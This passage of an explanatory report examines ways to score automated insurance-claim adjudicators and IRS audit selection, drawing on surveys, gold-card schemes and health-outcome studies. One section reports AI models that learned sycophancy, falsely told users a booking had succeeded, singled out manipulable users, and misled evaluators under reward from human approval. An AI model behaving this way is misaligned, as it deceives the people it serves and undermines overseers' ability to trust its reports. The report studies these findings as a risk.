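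Even this broader measure doesn't include the extra tax people pay because they hear that someone else was audited. Under IRS policy, the main purpose of choosing returns to audit is to encourage people to pay voluntarily, but none of the three targets measures this directly. The fees Medicare paid its recovery auditors didn't account for deterrence either.

### Why some audits have to stay random

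If the IRS audited only the people its model ranked highest, the selective labels problem would return. If the model wrongly gave farmers low scores, the IRS would not audit them and would never collect the evidence needed to correct those scores.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) uses IRS data to study how to combine the two purposes of auditing, raising money and estimating how much tax goes unpaid. It treats selection as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a gambler has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

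An agency can audit suspicious returns more often and still estimate the total correctly if it knows each return's chance of selection. The standard correction divides each result by that chance:

estimated total = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over all audited returns

Here yᵢ is the missing tax found on return i, and πᵢ is the probability that the agency would choose that return for audit. Suppose the IRS audits half of 10,000 suspicious returns and finds an average of $2,000 in missing tax per return. It also audits 1 percent of 90,000 ordinary returns and finds an average of $300. The estimated total is $20 million for the suspicious group and $27 million for the ordinary one. If the IRS had audited only the suspicious returns, it would have missed the larger sum in the ordinary group.

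Fewer random audits make the estimate less reliable. At a 1 percent audit rate, each ordinary return audited represents 100 returns, so one unusual discovery of $30,000 adds $3 million to the estimate. At 0.1 percent, the same discovery adds $30 million. Henderson and colleagues' method kept its estimates unbiased and raised a comparable amount of money, but the estimates varied more. The agency could choose how much reliability to give up for revenue.

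The random audits burden people with an intensive check without any evidence against them, but they also made all four of these studies possible.

### AI selection at the IRS in 2025 and 2026

The IRS's newer AI models learn from each year's returns rather than from past audits. They learn how the entries on a return usually relate to one another, calculate an expected amount for each entry, and raise the risk score when the reported amount is far from it. This keeps the models up to date, since audits can take more than a year to finish. But an unusual return isn't necessarily wrong. If most people in a trade hide their cash income, the returns of the few who report it all may look unusual.

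For individual tax returns that already have high discriminant scores, one of these models now recommends three entries per return for the examiner to question. The examiner can ignore the recommendations. The model replaced manual work by 14 employees, and the IRS estimates that moving those employees to audits could produce about $26 million a year in extra tax assessments.

Around January 2020, the IRS began developing another model to choose which returns to audit. In a pilot, the model increased the tax assessed per hour of audit work, but it also raised the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS hadn't decided whether to use the model. Better prediction can't settle whether the model is an improvement, because that depends on which of the two measures the agency prefers.

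The inspector general also found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its AI models worked better than the methods they replaced. In 2021, without a randomized trial, the IRS began using a model to select medium-sized companies for audits that would train new staff. Nearly half of the audits chosen by the previous method had ended with no change, but the IRS had no specific data on the results of audits the new model chose. For large partnerships, the IRS told the inspector general that it was reviewing a sample of returns its model had marked as free of risk, which is a good way to find out what the model misses.

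AI use has grown quickly since then, while the staff to support it has shrunk. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten reported in 2022. Of the 126, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most cases, the software produces a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit. TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to make up for some of the agency's staff cuts and increase tax collection.

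IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts could weaken the agency's audit selection models. Its research office lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. With fewer examiners, the IRS will also complete fewer audits and have less data for training and correcting the models. One official said the agency might never use one of them because there may be nobody to carry out the audits.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that four of the five high-impact AI projects the inspector general examined had no documents on how staff had tested the data. IRS managers said they had done the checks but hadn't made recording them a priority. The agency agreed to standardize the process and said it would complete impact assessments for its high-impact systems as of November 2026. That month, an IRS official said the agency was also piloting an AI agent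 for the later stages of possible fraud cases (Contestability, *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"*, 2026).

### How far the comparison with claims goes

Mail audits of EITC claimants most closely resemble insurance review. A person claims a benefit, and the IRS can hold back the refund while it asks for documents. If the IRS doesn't receive an adequate answer in time, it generally refuses the claim, much as a payer refuses a request with missing paperwork. Black and colleagues cite a study of these audits in which the IRS ruled against up to 75 percent of people because they didn't reply, the letter never reached them or their documents were insufficient.

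Some of those people may have been entitled to the money. Their cases still improve the agency's results on all three targets, because the IRS records a change in the tax owed, keeps the refund and spends little staff time. Similarly, a payer that scores itself on savings does better when patients never appeal. In both cases, the target is easiest to reach against people who can't easily defend themselves. But US law bars the IRS from judging individual employees by enforcement results, whereas naviHealth's case managers had to meet a target for the length of their patients' stays.

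The comparison is weaker for full audits of businesses and high earners, because choosing someone for an audit starts an inquiry, while denying a claim ends one unless somebody appeals. If the IRS picks an honest business owner, the audit takes up her time and worries her, but an examiner looks at the evidence and usually closes the case with no change, so the agency learns that it chose badly. If a payer wrongly denies a scan and the patient gives up, the payer doesn't find out about its mistake.

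The closest equivalent to a no-change rate in insurance would be the approval rate among requests sent to human reviewers. The Texas figures from the WISeR pilot imply a rate of about 58 percent. A vendor could lower that rate by choosing more carefully which requests to review or by refusing more of those it reviews, and the rate alone wouldn't show which it had done.

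## Scoring by clinicians' satisfaction

Doctors and their staff know well what the claims process is like for the people who go through it, which savings figures and audit results leave out. A practice that sends an insurer several requests a week can tell how long answers take, how often it has to send the same record twice, and whether a refusal letter fits the patient. But in the worked example, an adjudicator scored on clinicians' satisfaction approved every claim, including about 40 that didn't meet the rules. A survey of doctors can only improve an adjudicator if it separates their views of the process from their views of the decision.

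### What the ordering doctor can judge

Doctors can report reliably on what they deal with directly, such as the forms, the wait, the refusal letter and the conversation with the payer's reviewer, but they are less reliable on whether a refusal was right. Doctors who order a treatment have already decided that the patient needs it, so most refusals will look wrong to them.

The doctor may also earn money from the treatment. Mitchell (2013), in *Urologists' Use of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer*, studied urology practices that began offering an expensive form of radiotherapy themselves. The share of their newly diagnosed Medicare patients who got it rose from 13 to 32 percent, compared with a rise from 14 to 16 percent among similar urologists who had no stake in the equipment. The study was funded by the professional society of radiation oncologists, who compete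 for these patients, but the difference is too large to dismiss on that ground.

Not every request involves this conflict. A family doctor who prescribes a drug usually earns nothing when the pharmacy fills the prescription. Even then, an approval ends the doctor's paperwork and pleases the patient, and someone else pays. A specialist with no stake in the case can better judge the decision, which is why ProPublica took Little John Cupp's records to outside cardiologists.

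### What doctors say about prior authorization

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, surveys 1,000 practising physicians every year. The latest survey, from December 2025, asked 600 specialists and 400 primary care doctors 44 questions, according to West in *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*. The AMA uses the results in its campaign against prior authorization.

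The American Medical Association's *2024 AMA prior authorization physician survey* drew its respondents from a panel run by the medical website Medscape. Respondents had to spend at least 20 hours a week on patient care and deal with prior authorization in a typical week, so a doctor whom insurers had exempted from the process entirely would not have qualified.

The American Medical Association's *AMA survey* reports that in 2025 doctors and their staff completed an average of 40 prior authorization requests per doctor per week, which took 13 hours. Two in five doctors employed someone who worked only on these requests. When asked about individual insurers, 75 percent rated the burden from UnitedHealthcare as high or extremely high, compared with 56 percent for Blue Cross Blue Shield. Such comparisons are more useful than overall burden ratings, because a doctor who dislikes all prior authorization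 will rate every insurer poorly.

The answers about harm are harder to use. In the American Medical Association's *2025 AMA prior authorization (PA) physician survey* (2026), 26 percent of doctors said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. The question was whether this had "ever" happened, so a doctor who saw one case ten years ago should still say yes, even if insurers have improved since. The answers also don't give a rate per request or identify the insurer responsible. The figure was 29 percent in 2024, but with samples of 1,000, a three-point fall could easily be due to chance.

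Nearly a third of doctors said that insurers often or always deny their requests, while Medicare Advantage insurers denied only 7.7 percent of requests in 2024. These figures may be compatible, because at that rate a doctor who makes 40 requests a week gets about three denials, which may well feel like "often". A payer should therefore measure its denial rate by counting denials rather than by surveying doctors.

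The AMA did not ask doctors whether particular denials were correct, and some of its questions were about things doctors may not be able to see. For example, only 24 percent agreed that a licensed and qualified clinician reviews denials on medical grounds, but they don't see most of those reviews. Doctors who had discussed a case with the insurer's reviewer were in a better position to judge, and only 16 percent of them said the reviewer often or always had the right qualifications. The AMA's definition of those qualifications is demanding, since it requires a licence in the doctor's own state and the relevant specialty.

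### Winners and losers rate the same service

Benefit claimants are more likely to be satisfied with the service when their claim succeeds. *DWP claimant service and experience survey 2012* (Howat, Norden and Romanou, 2013) reports interviews with about 7,000 people who had claimed benefits from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Of those whose claim for Disability Living Allowance had succeeded, 86 percent were satisfied with the service, compared with 61 percent of those whose claim for that benefit or a similar one for older people had failed.

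With figures like these, an agency can raise its score by approving more claims. If it approves half its claims, overall satisfaction is 0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 61 = 73.5 percent. If it approves 80 percent and changes nothing else, satisfaction rises to 81 percent. The calculation assumes each group's ratings stay the same, but it shows why a single average is a poor measure of service.

The outcome of a decision can influence how people answer even unrelated questions. In 2020, Britain assessed disability claimants by telephone because of the pandemic, and a survey asked whether they would prefer a telephone or face-to-face assessment in future. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Summary* (2022) reports that 62 percent of people who were awarded a Personal Independence Payment chose the telephone, compared with 18 percent of those who were not. When the researchers accounted for age, gender,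 health conditions and earlier experience of assessments, the outcome was the only significant predictor of which they preferred. Resentment may explain only part of this difference, because some people may have been turned down because they couldn't explain their condition over the telephone, in which case their answer is useful criticism.

Good treatment seems to matter to claimants who are refused. In the 2012 survey, 18 percent of refused claimants were very satisfied. Of these, 76 percent thought the decision had taken a reasonable time, compared with 39 percent of other refused claimants. The explanation was very clear to 45 percent of the very satisfied group and 18 percent of the others. These differences may partly reflect satisfied people rating everything highly.

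Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, also reviewed 45 samples of people and found that fair procedures generally matter most to those who get a bad result. But the appearance of a fair procedure can have some of the same effect. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke too late to change the target still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. An insurer could therefore improve its ratings by offering doctors a friendly phone call that never changes a decision.

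One remedy is to survey people before they know the decision. The US Social Security Administration surveyed about 10,000 disability applicants while their claims were pending, then surveyed successful and refused applicants separately. Separate results stop an agency from improving its score just by approving more claims. The agency must also include refused claimants in the sample. The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP Customer Experience Survey, Benefit Customers 2024 to 2025* found that 87 percent of people were satisfied. For new claims for disabled children, however, the sample included only people whose claims had started, which appears to exclude those the department turned down.

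### Exempting doctors with high approval rates

A payer can also please doctors by asking less of them. Under "gold card" schemes, doctors whose requests are nearly always approved no longer need permission in advance. WISeR has one, and at least ten states had passed laws requiring such schemes by mid-2025, according to The Hospitalist.

The Texas law, passed in 2021, covers state-regulated health plans, about a fifth of the state's market. A doctor earned an exemption for a particular service by making at least five requests to an insurer within six months and getting at least 90 percent approved. Bowden (2023), in *Texas’ “Goldcarding” law*, reported the state insurance department's first results. Insurers had been approving 85 percent of requests, yet only 3 percent of doctors and other providers received an exemption. The main obstacle was volume, as only 4 percent had made enough requests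 for any one service. About three quarters of those qualified.

The share was still 3 percent in December 2024, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). In 2025, the Texas Legislature amended the law to extend the evaluation period to a year and make insurers report their exemptions to the state.

A longer period also makes the result depend less on luck. A doctor with only five requests needs all five approved to reach 90 percent. If each request has an independent 95 percent chance of approval, the doctor qualifies 77 percent of the time. If the chance is 85 percent, the doctor qualifies 44 percent of the time. With 20 requests, of which 18 must be approved, the stronger doctor qualifies 92 percent of the time and the weaker one still qualifies 40 percent of the time.

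Doctors and insurers can both manipulate the approval rate, as David Howard and a co-author point out in *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* (2025). Suppose an insurer approves 34 of a doctor's 40 requests, or 85 percent. The doctor can add 20 requests that are certain to succeed and reach 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. An insurer can lower the rate by no longer requiring authorization for services that are easily approved. That would keep doctors below the threshold, but it would also spare them many pointless requests, and California passed a law in October 2025 to phase out prior authorization for services with high approval rates. Texas judges each service separately, which prevents doctors from padding their rate with other services but is also why so few have enough requests to qualify.

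Exempt doctors might order less carefully once nobody is checking. In Texas, an insurer can withdraw an exemption only after reviewing a random sample of five to 20 of the doctor's claims and finding that fewer than 90 percent met its criteria. The doctor can then ask for an independent review. Unlike appeals, these samples can uncover care that the insurer should not have paid for. But the insurer chooses the sample size, which affects the result. A doctor whose claims meet the criteria 95 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of failing a sample of five, compared with 8 percent for a sample of 20.

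UnitedHealthcare started a national scheme in 2024. To qualify, a medical group needs an approval rate of at least 92 percent, after appeals, in each of two consecutive years. About 20 percent of the groups with enough requests qualified at first, and UnitedHealthcare says the number of qualifying groups has since grown by 80 percent. It also says 94 percent of respondents to its survey were satisfied with the scheme. The company surveyed its most active exempt users, so the figure excludes anyone who failed to qualify.

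Many doctors don't seem to know that such schemes exist. In the AMA's December 2024 survey, 843 of the 1,000 doctors rated the burden from UnitedHealthcare, which had launched its scheme three months earlier, but only 10 percent of doctors said that any of their insurers offered exemptions. Henry reports in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* that the share was 5 percent a year later. A regulator can't reliably learn from a survey whether an insurer has introduced a reform if the doctors haven't heard of it.

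Exemptions from review can cut paperwork without making any decision more lenient, but they give up whatever savings the reviews produced. In the Medicare drug study, reviews saved nearly ten times what the paperwork cost, yet doctors' ratings would reflect only the paperwork.

### Satisfied patients and the mortality dispute

There is evidence against relying on patients' satisfaction, even though patients, unlike doctors, don't earn money from their treatment. The best known is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey of almost 52,000 American adults. Respondents rated their doctors on listening, explaining, showing respect and spending enough time, and gave their care an overall mark.

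The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8 percent more on health care in the following year than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to stay in hospital, though less likely to visit an emergency department. Among the roughly 36,000 people whose deaths the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26 percent higher risk of dying. The researchers had adjusted for income, insurance, illness, earlier spending and other factors. They suggested that doctors who agree to patients' requests may provide unnecessary treatment, which costs money and sometimes does harm.

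The study can't establish that explanation. Seriously ill people may see their doctors more often and grow to trust them, and survey data on chronic conditions won't fully capture how ill someone is. The researchers found the higher death rate even after excluding people in poor health, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The survey also didn't record whether patients had asked for treatment they didn't need.

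Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, returned to the same survey and found that the result depended on how researchers analysed the data, and that many people's ratings changed from one year to the next. A review of 55 studies by Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) found that good patient experience usually goes with safer and more effective care. It is therefore doubtful that higher satisfaction causes deaths. The link with spending is more plausible, and is enough to make satisfaction a risky target for a payer.

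### Language models rewarded with approval

Software trained on people's approval can also learn to win it in ways its developers never intended. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

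Williams and colleagues (2024) had produced similar behaviour in experiments the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, which would barely show in an average over all users.

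A claims adjudicator trained on doctors' ratings could similarly learn which doctors reward approvals and be lenient with them, or which doctors accept a confident refusal without checking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the second danger is real. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After this training, the models were no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but people who had only a few minutes to check the work accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

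Later research has found that people still prefer models that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

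In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 percent, while deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. None of these experiments involved insurance claims, but they suggest that asking doctors whether a refusal letter was clear could be risky if a payer trains a model on the answers, since a clear letter can still be wrong.

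### Which questions could enter a score

The safest questions are about a single recent request and events that the doctor or office staff witnessed. The payer or an auditor should be able to check the answers against a record. The topics in CMS's planned survey for WISeR (ease, speed and clear explanations) come close to meeting these criteria, but "clear" needs a more concrete test.

| Question | Possible check | Use in a score |
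|---|---|---|
| How many times did your office resend the same record? | Submission log | Yes |
| How long did staff spend on this request? | Timed sample of offices | Yes |
| Did the refusal name the rule and the evidence that was missing? | The letter | Yes |
| Did the reviewer know what was in the file? | Recording of the call | Yes, with spot checks |
| Was the decision right? | A specialist with no stake in it | No, but useful for choosing cases to re-check |
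| Are you satisfied overall? | None | No |

Response times belong in the score too, but the payer's log measures them better than a doctor's memory does.

An independent body should choose which clinicians to survey, because a payer could select the most satisfied ones. It should report satisfaction separately for approved and refused requests and give each group a fixed weight, such as half, so that an adjudicator can't raise its score just by approving more requests. The adjudicator could still raise its score by refusing only the doctors who complain least, so the sample should include small practices and doctors who seldom appeal.

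These questions would reward an adjudicator for reading the file and explaining its decisions, but they would not stop it from politely and promptly refusing valid claims. They can therefore supplement a measure of correct decisions but can't replace it.

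## Scoring by patients' health outcomes

A score based on patients' health would count any harm that followed a refusal, which a survey of doctors' offices won't show. It would also count harm from treatment that patients were better off without. Scoring this way appeals to most people because better health is the point of paying for care. In a Yale article carried by Medical Xpress (2020), the economist Jason Abaluck argued for judging whole insurance plans by whether they make people live longer: "Let's reimburse plans based on what we actually care about."

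Health outcomes are also the hardest score to compute. A payer can read its savings from its accounts, but to score a decision by health, it has to work out how the decision changed the patient's health, which it can't tell from the patient's current condition alone.

### Only one outcome per patient

Let H₁ be a patient's health a year from now if the payer approves a request, and H₀ the patient's health if the payer refuses it. The benefit of approval is

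H₁ − H₀

In the worked example, b was the dollar value of this benefit, and the adjudicator was assumed to know it. In reality, each patient has only one of the two outcomes. If the payer approves a back injection and the pain fades, it might have faded anyway. Little John Cupp died after EviCore twice refused his heart procedure, but nobody can be certain that the procedure would have saved him. A second reviewer can reread a refused claim and judge whether it met the coverage rules, but can't observe how the patient would have done with the treatment.

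Comparing the outcomes of patients a payer approved with those of patients it refused can mislead, because sicker patients request more care and have stronger cases, so the two groups differ from the start. Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans*, found that this kind of difference can reverse a result. Among Medicare Advantage plans in the same county, those charging $100 a month more had yearly death rates 0.43 percentage points higher, even after adjustment for members' age, sex, race and eligibility for Medicaid. When the researchers removed the effect of sicker people choosing expensive plans, a $100 higher monthly premium was associated with a yearly death rate 0.58 percentage points lower.

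Patients' habits can mislead in the same way. Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021), in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, point out that people in drug trials who often miss doses tend to do worse even when their pills are placebos. Missing a placebo can't hurt anyone, so these people must differ in some other way that affects their health.

Harm also takes time to appear. Cupp died almost three months after the first refusal, so a score that covered only the 30 days after each decision would not have included his death. Waiting a year catches more of the harm, but by then some patients will have changed insurers and the payer may have replaced the software.

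### How many patients it takes

Deaths and hospital admissions are rare, so a score based on them can miss a good deal of harm. Suppose 5.0 percent of patients go into hospital within a year if the payer approves their requests, and 5.5 percent if it refuses. Of 200 refused patients, about 11 will go into hospital. Ten would have gone anyway and one will go because of the refusal, but nobody can tell which one.

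The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two admission rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.055 and 0.050,

n = 7.84 × 0.0995 / 0.000025 ≈ 31,000

That is 31,000 patients in each group, or 62,000 altogether. If refusals raised the rate to 6.0 percent instead, about 8,100 in each group would be enough.

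A payer that wants to compare two versions of its software needs many more patients. If the versions disagree on only one request in ten, a half-point effect on those patients averages out to 0.05 points across everyone who made a request. Detecting that difference takes about 3 million patients in each group. It would be much better to study only the requests on which the versions disagree and choose at random which version to follow.

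Doctors can't be expected to notice harm on this scale either. Chandra and colleagues calculate that a doctor with a perfect memory would need 30,000 patients to detect a 35 percent rise in a death rate of 1 percent, but a typical doctor has about 2,000.

### Designs that can measure the effect

Researchers can get around the missing outcome by comparing groups of patients who are alike except for how strictly somebody reviewed their requests.

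One way is to **assign requests at random to reviewers of differing strictness**. Imagine that one reviewer refuses 20 percent of requests and another refuses 10 percent, and that 5.5 percent of the first reviewer's patients later go into hospital, compared with 5.0 percent of the second's. Ten extra refusals per 100 patients led to half an extra admission, so each extra refusal raised the patient's risk by

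0.5 / 10 = 5 percentage points

This design works only if the reviewers affect patients solely through their refusals. If the strict reviewer is also slow, the result mixes the harm of refusal with the harm of delay. The strict reviewer must also refuse everyone the lenient one would have refused. The result then applies to borderline patients, whose treatment depends on who reads the file. These are the patients a payer affects when it makes its reviews slightly stricter. No study seems to have used this design to measure how insurers' denials affect health. Software that treats every request alike would remove the differences between reviewers that the design needs, so the payer would have to vary the software's threshold at random instead.

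**Staggered introduction** means bringing in a rule in some places before others and comparing how patients' health changes. The study of WISeR used this method to compare changes in the use of care, but not in health. Without places that start later, a rule's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes at the same time. The Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989) raised this problem about early studies of prior review, which insurers were introducing as many procedures were moving out of hospitals.

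In a **randomised exemption**, the payer picks some doctors by lottery and temporarily excuses them from a rule. It resembles a gold card, except that doctors earn a gold card through their approval rates. Nobody loses coverage they would otherwise have had, so it is probably the easiest of these designs to defend to patients.

### What studies of restrictions have found

In 1999, British Columbia's public drug plan, Pharmacare, stopped paying for respiratory drugs taken through a nebuliser, a machine that turns medicine into mist, unless the doctor applied on a patient's behalf and gave a good clinical reason. Schneeweiss, Maclure and colleagues persuaded the plan to exempt a random group of practices for six months, as they describe in *Clinical and economic consequences of a reimbursement restriction of nebulised respiratory therapy* (2004). Exempting a tenth of doctors for that long cost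 no more than delaying the whole policy by 18 days.

The researchers compared 449 patients under the restriction with 386 whose doctors were exempt. Patients under the restriction had 0.4 fewer emergency admissions per 100 people per month, but the margin of error ran from two fewer to one more. These patients had previously had about five or six such admissions per 100 people per month, so the researchers could not rule out an increase of around a sixth. Many exempt doctors also ignored their exemption. Spending on nebulised drugs fell 60 percent as much among their patients as among those under the restriction, which left a much smaller difference between the groups to measure.

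Schneeweiss and colleagues also followed 4,624 patients before and after the change and compared them with patients from earlier years. They concluded that the restriction had not increased hospital admissions. But they estimated 0.7 more admissions per 100 people per month, with a margin of error from zero to 1.3, so the result is less reassuring than their conclusion.

The closest evidence on reviewers of differing strictness comes from Shi's study of Medicare's recovery auditors. Where auditors checked an extra 1 percent of a hospital's admissions, the hospital admitted about 2 percent fewer patients. Shi used the midnight rule to test the effect on patients' health. After the rule came in, the share of after-midnight emergency patients whom hospitals admitted fell by 0.7 percentage points, and hospitals kept more of them under observation instead. These patients were no more likely to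 return to a hospital within 30 days.

The average could easily have hidden some harm. If one in ten of the affected patients had returned because of the change, the overall return rate would have risen by only 0.07 points. Shi therefore looked separately at moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by as much as 25 percent, and still found no increase in returns. That makes the result much more convincing, but return visits are only a rough proxy for health because they don't include patients who stay at home in pain.

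The study by Chandra and colleagues found serious harm. At the time, people in Medicare drug plans paid about a quarter of the cost of their drugs until total spending reached roughly $2,500 in a calendar year, and then paid the full price. People generally joined in the month they turned 65 and got the whole $2,500 however late in the year that was. Their birth month therefore determined, effectively at random, how much drug spending they had per month before the price jumped. Someone who joined in February had about $228 a month, while someone who joined in September had $628.

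Among people whose early spending put them on course to reach the limit, having $100 less a month raised the monthly death rate by 0.0164 percentage points (13.9 percent), or one extra death a month for every 6,100 people. The researchers found no such effect among people who spent too little to reach the limit, and the effect was reversed among the few who spent so much that their drugs became almost free again. It is hard to think of another explanation that would fit all three groups.

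Patients were bad at choosing which drugs to give up. Those at the highest risk of a heart attack or stroke cut back on their heart drugs four times as much as people at lower risk. In a survey of Medicare-age people taking medication, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

This study was about prices, not denials. A doctor who hears of a denial can prescribe something else or reduce the dose gradually, whereas a patient who leaves the pharmacy without the drug because of its price may not tell anyone. Still, about half of the people affected by prior authorization in the Medicare drug study took no substitute, and some of them may have faced the same danger.

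These results probably differ largely because of what patients got instead. In British Columbia, patients could switch to inhalers, which deliver the drug to the lungs more efficiently. The American hospitals kept their patients under observation. The people who ran out of drug coverage often stopped taking the drugs. A payer would therefore need to measure health separately for each type of service, and could get a sample of 62,000 patients only for the most common types.

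### Public ratings and deaths

Medicare already publishes a quality rating of one to five stars for each Medicare Advantage plan and pays bonuses to plans with four or five. The ratings depend on satisfaction surveys and measures of clinical quality but leave out deaths. Abaluck and colleagues tested whether plans with more stars keep more of their members alive.

The researchers studied plans that closed. When a plan with a high death rate shuts down, its members have to move, and most end up in plans with more typical death rates. If the old plan had been causing extra deaths, the members' death rate should then fall compared with that of people in similar plans that stayed open. If the old plan had merely attracted sick people, the members' death rate should stay high.

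Members' death rate fell almost exactly as much as the difference between their old and new plans predicted. The study covered more than 11 million yearly member records from 2008 to 2011, and about 4.7 percent of members died each year. Moving to a plan one standard deviation better cut the death rate by about 1.1 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

Star ratings were almost useless for finding these better plans. Each extra star was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points lower, but the standard error was 0.12, so the true difference could easily be zero. The researchers estimated that the ratings explained at most about 0.1 percent of the variation in plans' effects on deaths. The data end in 2011, three years after the ratings began, so later versions of the ratings may do better.

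Spending was a better guide. Plans that paid out ten percentage points more of their premiums in claims had death rates 0.14 percentage points lower. This suggests that a payer scored on savings may move away from the plans that keep people alive. The finding doesn't prove that denials cause deaths, because plans that spend more may also have better hospitals in their networks, and Abaluck and colleagues lacked the data to separate these causes. For the same reason, a plan's death rate can't be used to score its adjudicator.

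Competition doesn't push insurers to improve patients' health either. The researchers estimate that people choosing a plan would pay at most about $300 a year to cut their risk of dying by one percentage point. By conventional measures of the value of a life, that reduction is worth at least $6,500.

### When cost stands in for health

Health is hard to measure, and the figures that payers already record, such as spending, can be poor substitutes for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this in commercial software that helped hospitals and insurers choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The software was supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost.

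The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poorer people find it harder to get care even when they have insurance. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Closing this gap would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

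The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the 3 percent with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The company and the researchers tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. They planned to put an improved measure into a later version, but the 2019 paper can't show whether patients ever benefited. Researchers have since found a similar problem in how the IRS chooses which tax returns to audit.

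An adjudicator trained this way could make the problem worse over time. If it denies a patient's scan, the insurer spends less on that patient this year. A model that uses low spending as a sign of good health may then predict that the patient needs less care next year.

### Whether an adjudicator should maximise health

An adjudicator is authorised to apply coverage rules, not to do whatever improves health the most, and a perfect measure of health would not change that. Suppose two patients request the same $1,000 service and both meet the rules. One can expect $3,000 worth of health from it and the other, who is older, only $800. An adjudicator that maximised health on a fixed budget would refuse the older patient, who has paid the same premiums for the same coverage. It might also pay for things that no policy covers, such as an air conditioner for someone with asthma.

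Coverage rules also reflect what people are willing to spend. As *Control over the Utilization of Medical Services* argues, beyond some point another service is worth less than what people must give up to pay for it, so whether care is appropriate is partly an economic question. Members, employers and governments can reasonably disagree about where that point is, and an adjudicator has no special standing to decide it.

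This is a good objection to training an adjudicator to maximise health, but not to measuring health. Many disputed denials rest on a rule that the service must be medically necessary, which is supposed to mean that the patient needs it. If patients denied a service under this rule do much worse than similar patients whose requests were approved, the rule isn't doing what it is supposed to do.

Reviewers don't always follow the written criteria. Relias Media's *URs may not adhere to criteria, study finds* describes a 1997 study in *JAMA* in which 29 percent of proposed operations met the criteria, yet reviewers recommended 78 percent. They never rejected an operation that met the criteria, so they must have approved about 69 percent of those that didn't. A score based on the criteria would count all of those approvals as wrong. Only evidence about the patients' later health could show whether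 the reviewers were too lenient or the criteria too strict.

One sensible approach would be to score the adjudicator on whether it applies the rules correctly, and to run a randomised trial every few years to test whether the rules themselves are good. The payer would then not need a health outcome for each decision, and the people responsible for the rules would decide how to change them.

### What the score would teach

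An adjudicator scored on how well its approved patients do can raise its score by refusing patients who are likely to do badly. For example, an operation might halve the risk of a serious complication, from 4 to 2 percent in low-risk patients and from 40 to 20 percent in high-risk patients. If the adjudicator approves 100 patients from each group, 22 of the 200 have a complication, or 11 percent. If it refuses the high-risk patients, who benefit most from the operation, the complication rate among approved patients falls to 2 percent, but the total number of complications across both groups rises to 42.

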